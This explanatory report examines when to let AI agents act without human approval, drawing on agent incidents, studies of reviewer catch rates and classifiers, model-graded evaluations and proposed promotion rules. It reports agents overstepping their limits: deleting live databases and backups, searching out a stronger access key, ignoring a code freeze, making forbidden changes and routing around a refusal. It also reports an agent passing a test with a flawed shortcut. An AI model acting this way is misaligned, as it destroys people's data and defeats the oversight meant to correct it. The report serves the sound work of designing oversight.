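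A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it along with the original. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups this way, and the developer with the linked folders lost the stored file history that could have restored them. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt does not remove those abilities. A backup should therefore require credentials the agent cannot access, and somebody should practice restoring from it.

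A third sign is that nothing limits how much the agent can do before someone looks. The developer expected about 7,300 deletions, so a limit of 10,000 would have left room for the expected work and stopped the job with more than 45,000 files still in place. A limit on the number of actions would not have helped PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage, so a team also needs a limit on the size of each action or a delay before it becomes final. The shop's "don't ask again" rule limited each refund to $25 but not the number of refunds, so a fault that issued a $25 refund every second would cost $90,000 in an hour.

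Reversals, which are actions that people have to undo or correct afterwards, are another warning sign. A team should count them per hundred actions, because the total will rise as the agent does more work even if the rate doesn't. The published accounts of these incidents include no such counts, so the case for tracking them rests mainly on reasoning. The closest example is Lemkin's complaint about ignored freezes, which suggests also counting broken instructions that do no harm. A low rate means little if nobody is checking the agent's work, but a rising rate is a reason to restore approval, and a team can make that automatic.

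### Are these ordinary access-control mistakes?

Amazon's defense of Kiro can also apply to the other incidents. Companies were leaving powerful keys in files and skipping reviews long before they had agents. On this view, they need better access controls, and a signed statement about what an agent may do would have changed nothing.

The loss of DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering, best fits this objection. In early 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move another website onto the same cloud infrastructure. Claude advised against sharing it, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev didn't think a separate setup was worth the trouble and cost. The work relied on Terraform, which can create or destroy a whole collection of servers and databases. It can list its planned changes so that someone can check them first.

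Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish what was live from what was safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data, when it should have removed only duplicates. It also deleted the snapshots that Grigorev was counting on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. The lasting cost was a higher AWS bill, as Grigorev reports in his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

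Grigorev had let Claude Code both prepare the plan and carry it out, without reviewing it himself. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) replied that checking the plan is the whole point of having two steps, whoever runs them. The commenter is right, and inexperience doesn't explain the lapse, since Grigorev teaches Terraform. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* attributes the loss to "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". If someone had asked Grigorev to sign a statement allowing the agent to apply unread plans to a live system, he might well have refused.

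A recorded decision would probably have helped Amazon too. Someone writing down what Kiro could do alone would have had to consider whether an agent should inherit an engineer's access, and whether the usual second approval applied to it. A recorded decision would have helped PocketOS less. Crane did not know what the token could do, so a statement limiting the agent to the test environment would have been mistaken unless someone had searched for keys while preparing it. At Replit, the agent deleted the data despite a clear decision, because no software enforced that decision.

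So the objection is right that a written decision is not enough, and that the most dependable repairs after these incidents were technical. But access controls can only enforce a choice that somebody has made. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower tokens. To pick the right one, someone had to work out what the job required and who or what might find the token later.

An agent also makes old mistakes more dangerous. A powerful key left in a forgotten file may do no harm for years if the people who could use it have no reason to, but the PocketOS agent went looking for a key when its own didn't work.

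## What happens when review never ends

After reading about deleted databases, a team may decide that a person should approve everything an agent does, with no plan to stop. Work then waits until someone is free to approve it, and reviewers may keep approving long after they have stopped catching mistakes. The shop's manager has just restored approval for every refund, which makes sense while somebody checks the old cases. If nobody revisits that choice, the shop will spend $73,000 a year on review without knowing what it gets for the money.

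### Work that waits for people

An agent that needs approval can act no faster than its reviewers approve its proposals. Suppose the shop's reviewers work Monday to Friday. The agent keeps proposing refunds over the weekend, so by Monday morning about 400 customers are waiting for their money, and the reviewers are under pressure to clear the queue quickly.

The main drawback for coding agents is that the programmer has to stay nearby. Anthropic writes that with approval for every command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away." In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a developer at the payroll company Gusto says that work across several code repositories used to stall whenever the agent needed access to another folder, but now runs without stopping in auto mode.

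Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. The teams that were already most productive may have adopted it first, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more working software. The difference is some evidence that waiting slows teams down, but it doesn't reliably predict how much another team would gain.

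Much of the wait for approval may prevent little harm. When Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made that judgment from limited context, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, so another business would have to measure its own share. Still, a team that requires approval for every action probably spends most of its reviewers' time on actions it could undo.

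### How much reviewers catch

In a controlled study of Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether reviewers catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

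The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. This means 116 commands got past the classifier, and people caught about 5% of them. Having the same people also review every command would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%. They might do better if they saw only the doubtful cases, because they would have far fewer prompts to answer, but the study didn't test that.

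Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead. The sample is large enough that chance is a minor worry. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer working on a live system may read the prompts more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. The published results don't include how many harmless commands either side stopped.

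Two smaller, independent studies found that reviewers caught much more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains raw invoice rows that the user had said not to send. Volunteers who saw only a short description stopped 45% of the bad requests, compared with 76% for those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of how earlier steps led to it. The better-informed group took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Volunteers who saw a plain log of the same facts did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

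Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped 59.6% of those. In another group, a model let some actions through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that overstepped. That group stopped 53.9%, so fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful. Some of the seven were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and approving them was not always a mistake.

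| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests each person saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, restriction and consequence shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 paid participants | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The catch rate therefore depends heavily on the conditions. The two smaller studies had short sessions, requests in plain language and many bad requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they are for most agents in real use. Anthropic's set-up is therefore more realistic in one important respect, but its 13.6% figure is for programmers' commands, not refunds.

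The shop can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by copying Anthropic's method. It would add refunds it knows are wrong to the queue, make sure no money is paid out if they are approved, and count how many the reviewers reject. Until then, the 1,960 large refunds that reviewers approved without a single rejection are weak evidence that the refunds were correct. If 1% of them were wrong, that is about 20 mistakes. Reviewers who stop 5% of mistakes would be expected to catch one of the 20, so catching none would be unsurprising. The 20 mistakes would have cost $12,000, on top of $1,960 for the review. Most of the shop's approvals took under three seconds, while volunteers with the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 16.

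### Why review gets worse

Reviewers can also lose the ability to judge the work. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* summarizes an argument by AI ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that while a system works well, the people overseeing it have little reason to practice doing the job themselves. When a rare and difficult case arrives, they need expertise they haven't used in a long time. The researchers propose that reviewers state their reasons before they approve something important. This would slow the work down, so it suits large refunds better than small ones.

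Reviewers must also have the authority to stop a decision without being penalized for it, says Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. At the shop, a reviewer whose manager counts only refunds cleared per hour has a reason to approve them all.

Too many prompts can drive people to switch off review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less review than one that requires it only for the actions that matter.

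### Replacing a person with an automatic check

Anthropic's study compares human approval with an automatic check, so it doesn't support having neither. A team that turns off approval because people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and puts nothing in its place, will catch none. The 89% figure also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. Anthropic built its classifier to detect things like destructive commands, and it can't check whether a customer's bank has already returned the money. The shop would have to build its own check for refunds and measure how well it works.

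Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of this from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's check adds.

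The other comparison uses real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 stood for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

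These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could explain the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged every harmful session, for a total of 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The result agrees with the controlled study, but it would be weak evidence alone.

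### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence came from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasted this with Claude Code, where only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

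Anthropic acknowledges that the five-hour and 42-minute figures are not directly comparable, so the difference between them does not necessarily show unused ability. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while a turn's length is the time the agent spent. If an agent can do a five-hour job in half an hour, a half-hour turn already uses all of that ability. METR's tests also had no interruptions or real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user steps in. The 50% success rate behind METR's figure would be far too low for an agent that pays refunds unattended.

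The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence of an overhang, although they cover only programming at one company, and a model judged which tasks had succeeded. Even if the overhang is large, a team still wouldn't know which actions it could safely permit. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval for every action will "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." It would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, a test that suits coding better than refunds.

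### The case for withholding permission

A low catch rate among reviewers is not enough reason to let the agent act alone. The team can also improve the review, restrict the agent to giving advice, or have people do the work. An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the person answering it refuses. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports a further weakness described by Amazon's Eric Brandwine, which is that an agent told only "no" may try to reach the same goal another way, though it does better when it is also given the reason. For a serious risk, taking away the tool is safer than relying on reviewers to refuse every time.

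*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that has deliberately withheld full autonomy from its agents. PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but asks before riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it never asks. The default is "approve", and the team has not moved any class of action to "autopilot".

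The agents can already read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because changing their own settings there could widen their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Two attempts to reconstruct images of a black hole failed because some of the software was missing. With the user's approval, an agent rebuilt the missing software and resubmitted the job, which finished without errors. The repair took less than an hour. Thareja and colleagues, who saw this success, still want evidence that an agent can resubmit jobs reliably without human correction before they let it do so alone. One success isn't enough to show that, and neither are several if the developers picked them.

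To collect the evidence, the software records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. This is a good use of temporary review because each answer helps the team decide whether the review is still necessary. But Thareja and colleagues had collected no answers when they wrote the paper, and they don't give a required success rate or a date for making that decision.

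Another reason to withhold permission is that a correct result can hide a bad method. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh studied a biology lab that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The scientists found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

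Passi and Singh conclude that overseers must know what the agent can and can't do, be able to see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. Approval prompts let overseers step in but don't necessarily provide the other three. Seeing what an agent is doing can take a lot of work. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

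They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their fieldwork doesn't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, but Anthropic's results are consistent with their argument. The case for withholding permission is therefore harder to make, because an organization that keeps people in charge has to keep giving them the time, training and authority to do the job, even after months in which nothing has gone wrong.

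### Refusing and postponing

A reasoned refusal records which actions the agent may not take alone, the reason, the evidence that would change the answer, and a date for reviewing the decision. Indefinite postponement keeps the approval requirement in place without recording any of this. PegasusAI Studio's refusal includes the first three, at least in outline, but no date.

Postponing the decision is easy because asking each time feels safe. In Yan's study, 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask", which put off the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them about actions that overstepped the task, they approved 133 of 199.

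Companies can be just as vague about when review should end. Babak Hodjat of the technology firm Cognizant told TechTarget, "As we trust the system more, we want to delegate more". Mike Kazmier of Banyan Software, by contrast, saw "zero chance" of businesses letting AI run completely autonomously. Neither names a test for ending review in these interviews. Without one, Cognizant could drift into giving permission too early, and Banyan could keep reviewing work that no longer needs it.

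Several signs suggest that a team is postponing a decision:

- Nobody can say what result would be good enough to end the review.
- The team doesn't record what reviewers change or reject. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.
- The review date has passed, or keeps moving although nobody has gathered new evidence.
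- The same rule covers reading a record and sending a payment.
- Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds, and nobody has tested whether they would notice a mistake.
- People quietly use "don't ask again" or bypass modes to get their work done.

A long record of approvals can mislead a team. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these choices, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A manager might take the shop's 1,960 approvals as proof of reliability and end the review too soon, or take them as proof of careful supervision and never end it.

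The shop's manager decides that for the next eight weeks the agent may not pay large refunds unattended. The written reason is that a mistake costs $600 and the existing approvals don't show how often the agent makes one. During those weeks, somebody will recheck a sample of old cases and plant some wrong refunds to test the reviewers. Small refunds also keep their approval step, but the manager sets an earlier date to reconsider it because they account for most of the waiting.

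## Why an evaluation score does not become permission

Rechecking old refunds by hand is slow, so somebody at the shop may suggest testing the agent on past complaints instead and letting it pay refunds unattended if it scores well. The test is worth running, but its result won't change what the agent may do until a person changes a setting. The usual tools don't record why that person changed it.

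### From the test to the settings file

Promptfoo is a tool for testing language models and the software around them. Its guide *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* explains how to run the tests automatically whenever someone changes the software. The tool writes a file with the number of successes, failures and errors, and a score for each case. A sample script calculates the pass rate and, if it is below 95%, stops the build, the automatic process that prepares a new version for release.

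The documentation gives no reason for choosing 95%, and another of its samples stops the build after a single failure. The 95% script also leaves errors out of the pass rate. If 86 of 100 cases succeed, four fail and ten end in an error, the pass rate is 86 out of 90, or 95.6%, and the build goes ahead.

If the new version of the shop's agent passes its evaluation, it goes live with the same permissions as the old one. Refunds that needed approval before still need it, and if a reviewer once chose "don't ask again", that rule still applies. If the new version fails, it doesn't go live, and the old one keeps running with its permissions unchanged.

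Other evaluation tools produce similar output. One from Microsoft runs an agent on a set of test queries and produces a summary report. Microsoft also recommends a release process in which each version of an agent must pass several evaluations before it moves to the next environment. This process determines which version runs, but not what that version may do without asking for approval.

A person writes the permission settings in a different file. In Vibe Code, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, a user types "always", "ask" or "never" beside the name of each tool, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. The user can also list commands that the agent may always run or must never run, and choose among four modes, from one that asks before every tool use to one that approves everything. When the agent asks for approval, the user can pick "Always allow it".

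Claude Code keeps its allow-rules in a similar file. Anthropic says it looks first for a rule that denies the action, then for one that requires a prompt, and last for one that allows it. The rules have no place for a test result. A developer could write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before it uses a tool, to look up a score. The developer would still have to decide which actions the score covered and how high it had to be.

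Vibe Code also has a counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode. Its classifier judges each proposed action in light of the user's request and does not use the agent's past results. An agent that had failed half its tests would get the same answer about the same command as one that had passed them all.

Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* advises customers of its coding agent to approve certain tools automatically "only after you're comfortable" with how the agent uses them. Like OpenAI's advice to wait for confidence, this does not specify who should judge or on what evidence.

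### Where measurements do decide

Software teams do automate some decisions based on measurements. In automated canary analysis, a team sends a small share of its users to a new version of a program and leaves the rest on the old one. Monitoring software compares the two versions' error rates and response times. The software then acts without needing anyone's approval, giving the new version more users if that version does about as well as the old one and moving everyone back if it does worse.

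Some teams apply a similar rule before release. Grafana Labs teaches users of k6, its tool for testing how software performs under load, to turn their limits into "automated deploy decisions". A version that breaches a limit doesn't go live.

People still choose the limits, but software can do the rest because it can count many of the errors itself. A web page that fails to load, for example, produces an error code, but a refund to the wrong customer is logged as a success because the payment goes through.

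The shop also has far fewer cases to learn from than a large website. A website with a million requests a day can send 5% of them to a new version, and if 1% of those fail, it will see 500 errors within a day. If the shop let its agent pay 5% of the small refunds unattended, that would be eight a day, and the same error rate would produce one mistake about every 12 days. By the time anyone noticed, the customer would have the money, whereas a website can usually return to its old version in minutes.

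Canary analysis also needs an old version that already does the same job. Once the shop's agent has permission to pay refunds, the shop could use the method to help decide whether to replace the agent's model. But when the agent first pays refunds alone, the shop can compare it only with the people who have been approving them, and it hasn't yet measured how many mistakes those people let through.

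### What a score leaves out

Suppose a developer at the shop tests the agent on 100 past complaints, and it handles 98 correctly. The manager would need to know six more things before using that result to let the agent do anything unattended.

| What is missing | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| The action covered | How many of the 100 complaints called for a refund, and how many only for a reply? |
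| The cost of an error | Were the two mistakes small refunds, costing $160 together, or large ones, costing $1,200? |
| The uncertainty | Would another 100 complaints give 98 again, or 94? |
| The configuration tested | Did the test use the model, instructions, tools and keys that the shop uses now? |
| The human review around the agent | Did anyone correct the agent's proposals before the developer counted them? |
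| A person who answers for the result | Who accepts the loss if the agent pays the wrong customers? |

A general evaluation score may not measure the action that needs permission. Microsoft gives the example of a support agent that should pay refunds below a limit, pass likely fraud to a person and decline requests outside the policy. Common measures such as helpfulness and relevance don't test these rules directly, so an agent can score well and still break them.

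Human review can make an agent look more accurate than it is, and this effect is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent gets four refunds in 100 wrong and reviewers stop two of them. A manager who counts only the wrong refunds that were issued may conclude that the agent is 98% accurate, but without the reviewers there would be four errors instead of two. A team that plans to remove the review has to measure the accuracy of the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them.

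Better testing can fill some of these gaps. Promptfoo's results file already includes the test settings, and a team can label each run with the code version. Running more cases would reduce the uncertainty, since 100 are too few to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one. But no test can make someone responsible for the result. The developer who set the threshold for the build decided which versions were good enough to release, but probably had no authority to accept losses on the company's behalf.

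### When another model does the grading

Many scores come from a language model that reads a record of what the agent did and judges whether the agent did well. Im (2026) tested this method in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents can look up and change records, and must follow each business's written policy.

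In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's own scoring fails the agent because it compares the final database with an answer key, but the model grading the conversation passes it.

Im ran 2,160 such conversations and graded each in several ways. When the model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. In almost all the disagreements, the model was too lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed against the answer key.

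Im's counts imply an overall pass rate of 95.6% when the model does the grading and 53.4% when the answer key is used. With Promptfoo's sample threshold of 95%, the build would pass on the first result and fail on the second, although the agents had done the same things. Because the model grades consistently, a team that reran the grading as a check would get nearly the same reassuring number.

Two people then labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the other verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had changed data it should have left alone, and 55 in which it had done everything right. Im also tried a simple check, with no model, that compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one.

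| Method of grading | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the written policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check for unexpected changes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 |

A stronger model was a better grader, but it still approved more than half of the forbidden changes. Giving it the policy made it so strict that it rejected most of the good work. At the shop, its score might keep a reliable agent from working unattended for months.

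The simple check did well on forbidden changes because it looked at what the agent had done to the data and ignored how the conversation read. But it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which human reviewers found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. For example, the check would pass an agent that refunded $90 instead of $9.

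Eleven cases is a small sample, and the agents used GPT-4.1 models from April 2025, which are well behind current ones. Newer agents may make fewer forbidden changes. The labels have weaknesses too. Im and a colleague at the same organization did the labeling, and at first they agreed on only 65% of the conversations when judging whether the agent had followed the policy. If people reading the same policy disagree that often, a single figure for "policy compliance" is hard to interpret, whoever or whatever produces it.

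Im recommends that teams not decide a release on a model's score alone unless they have checked the model's grading. Im also recommends running the simple check alongside the model's grading. The shop could do both with little work. For each past complaint in its test, somebody would write down whether a refund was due and how much, and the developer would compare that with what the agent paid. Comparing the amounts would catch some of the mistakes that Im's check missed.

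### Proposals that link evidence to authority

Several projects from 2026 try to connect test results to what an agent may do. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results that ends in a recommendation of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. The software reads a record of the agent's answers and tool use, along with the verdicts on them. It recommends BLOCK only if the deployment is for a prohibited purpose or the record contains a proven failure. A failure counts as proven only if ordinary code or an identified person reached the verdict and there is evidence of something the agent actually did. If that evidence shows only part of the behavior, the failure must also recur in every repeat test.

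The score alone does not determine the recommendation. In two of Bousetouane's examples, a credit agent and an exam-grading agent each followed a planted instruction and got a readiness score of 49. The credit agent followed the instruction again in all five repeat tests, so the recommendation was BLOCK. The exam-grading agent never followed it again, so the recommendation was REVIEW, which sends the case to a person. Verdicts from a panel of models can also lead to REVIEW but never to BLOCK, however many models agree. Im's results suggest that this caution is sensible.

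PASS means only that the evaluation produced no objections. A made-up example with three customer exchanges and only four verdicts gets a PASS. The recommendation also covers releasing an agent as a whole, so the shop would still have to work out which refunds it applied to. Bousetouane works for the company that makes EIO-Agents and describes the current version as a candidate release, with no independent implementation yet. The paper gives worked examples but no case of an organization using the recommendation to control a live agent.

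Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, come closer to granting permission. They propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and specify the evidence an agent must supply to reach each level above the first. Their software reads an agent's session logs and checks the work the agent reported as finished against independent evidence, such as a test that ran after its last edit. At the level where several agents build on one another's work, at least 95% of the tasks marked complete would need such evidence. An agent whose results got worse would lose its level automatically.

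In 45 sessions from one developer, 136 of 322 completed tasks (42.2%) had the evidence, so the agents were far from that target. This figure may be too high, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed. Khan and Kumar K S have not built the part that would enforce the levels, so for now Soei's output is information for a person to act on.

Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) presents two open-source projects as "a closed loop from evaluation to enforcement." The first, ASSERT, turns a company's written policies into test cases and finds where the agent breaks them. The second, the Agent Control Specification, puts checks at five points in an agent's work, including tool use. According to Microsoft, each check ends in one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate.

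A developer still has to decide how to act on an evaluation's results. In a demonstration with a bank's support agent, Microsoft tested two kinds of bad behavior and needed a different control for each, a fixed rule for one and a second model for the other. Somebody had to read the test results, work out what had gone wrong, and choose each control and where to put it.

The control specification is part of a larger Microsoft toolkit in which an agent's score does affect what it can do. The toolkit's features include a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and "execution rings" that give agents different levels of access (Microsoft, 2026). Khandelwal, writing on a site about AI governance, says new agents start in the most restricted ring, where they can only read, and reach others by demonstrating trust. The team can set the thresholds, and an agent's score falls over time without further signs of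 good behavior.

There is therefore some connection between a score and permission, but the trust score describes the agent as a whole. The shop's agent might earn a high score by looking up thousands of orders correctly, which would be little evidence of how well it handles refunds. There is no common standard yet for granting permission for a single kind of action based on the agent's test results for that action and the harm a mistake could do.

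### A promotion rule in full

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit rule for granting permission. They treat each of an agent's skills separately, and move it from drafts that a person reviews in full, through actions that a person approves, to acting alone under monitoring. The agent can't promote itself. The rule depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The software calculates this for one window at a time, meaning a fixed number of consecutive outputs. A skill moves up a level if it meets all of these conditions:

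1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
3. If the team has a validated way to score outputs automatically, a large enough share of the outputs in the window reach the required score.
4. A person has authorized the promotion, and the software has recorded it.

In symbols, the first two conditions are ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago) and ρ(now) ≤ τ, where ρ is the fraction of outputs in a window that were corrected and τ is the limit.

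Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 small refunds and a limit of 2%. It also requires 95% of the refunds to reach the automatic score, and they do. The manager is willing to sign. The outcome then depends on the first two conditions:

| Case | Corrections three windows earlier | Corrections now | Rate lower than before? | Within the 2% limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improves | 10 (5%) | 2 (1%) | Yes | Yes | Promoted |
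| The agent is steadily good | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) | No | Yes | Blocked |
| The agent needs no corrections | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | Blocked |
| The agent stays poor and reviewers lose interest | 8 (4%) | 1 (0.5%) | Yes | Yes | Promoted |

The third agent can't be promoted, however long it goes without a correction, because its corrections are already at zero and can't fall. An agent that started badly and improved could overtake it. The shop could get the third agent promoted by letting it get worse and then improve. Weber and Taneja want the condition to detect real improvement despite normal variation, but improvement matters less than whether the agent is now good enough.

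Changing "lower than" to "no higher than" would let both steady agents through, but it would still block an agent that went from no corrections to one in 200, a rise that could easily be chance. It would be better to drop the first condition for any agent whose correction rate has stayed within the limit for several windows.

In the fourth case, the agent gets ten refunds wrong in each window. Reviewers correct eight in the first window but only one in the second, so the correction rate falls although the agent hasn't improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting errors occasionally, as the shop plans to do, but the rule doesn't require it. An automatic score could expose the problem if it is more reliable than the graders in Im's study.

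The rule includes the kind of action and a person who authorizes it, two things that a bare score leaves out. It doesn't include how serious a mistake would be, although a team could set a lower limit for large refunds than for small ones. It also doesn't account for uncertainty, because Weber and Taneja don't fix the length of a window. With windows of ten, going from one correction to none would count as improvement.

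Weber and Taneja haven't tested whether the rule promotes the right agents. Their pilot compared ways of producing answers, using 40 to 60 prompts for each and a model to grade the results. It included no promotions, and they report no use of the rule in a live business.

### Should the last step be automatic?

The Digital Apprentice requires a person to approve every promotion but makes demotion automatic. Some teams may question what the person adds, since a busy manager will probably sign whenever the software shows that every condition has been met, much as reviewers approve prompts out of habit. The signature would then delay a reliable agent without making an unreliable one any safer. A manager who set the conditions carefully has arguably already made the decision.

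Companies already let software approve individual actions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting in Codex, its coding agent, that sends approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. That model can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions but must refuse critical ones. OpenAI uses this setting internally so that Codex can continue with routine tasks and still stop for riskier ones.

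A reviewing model that wrongly approves an action affects only that action, but an automatic rule that wrongly grants permission lets the agent repeat the error until somebody notices. If the shop's agent gets 5% of small refunds wrong, letting it pay them unattended would cost $640 a day, while reviewing a reliable agent's small refunds for longer than necessary costs $160 a day. This is a good reason to make it easier for software to take permission away than to grant it.

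A person can also ask why a number has changed. An automatic rule would have promoted the fourth agent in the table, but a manager who looked at a few of the refunds might have found the mistakes. The manager may know that the shop is about to start selling in a new country, which would make the old results a poor guide. These advantages are lost if the manager approves the promotion without checking.

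Automatic restrictions need testing as well. Im tried adding a model that checked each change before the agent made it. In one case, the model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, and the agent never made it. The model had received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared after that. Overall, the checks didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes.

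If an action can be undone easily and at little cost, software can reasonably grant permission under conditions that a named person has signed in advance, including a limit on the total loss and an end date. This is still a recorded decision, because the person has accepted the risk that the conditions are wrong. Refunds are hard to get back, so the shop's manager lets software restore the approval step on its own, but only a person who has reviewed a sample of the agent's proposals may remove it.

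## Choosing what to permit and how reliable it must be

Before the manager removes an approval step, somebody has to decide which actions the agent will take alone and how often it may get them wrong. They can't decide either from an overall success rate. If each day the agent gets 0.1% of 800 order lookups and 5% of 200 refunds wrong, its success rate is 98.9%, but ten of its about 11 daily mistakes are refunds.

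Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that with any weighted average of scores, one system can come out ahead of another overall and still be worse at what matters most. Lonkar would set a separate limit for each critical kind of error and use the average only to rank systems that meet every limit.

### One permission for each kind of action

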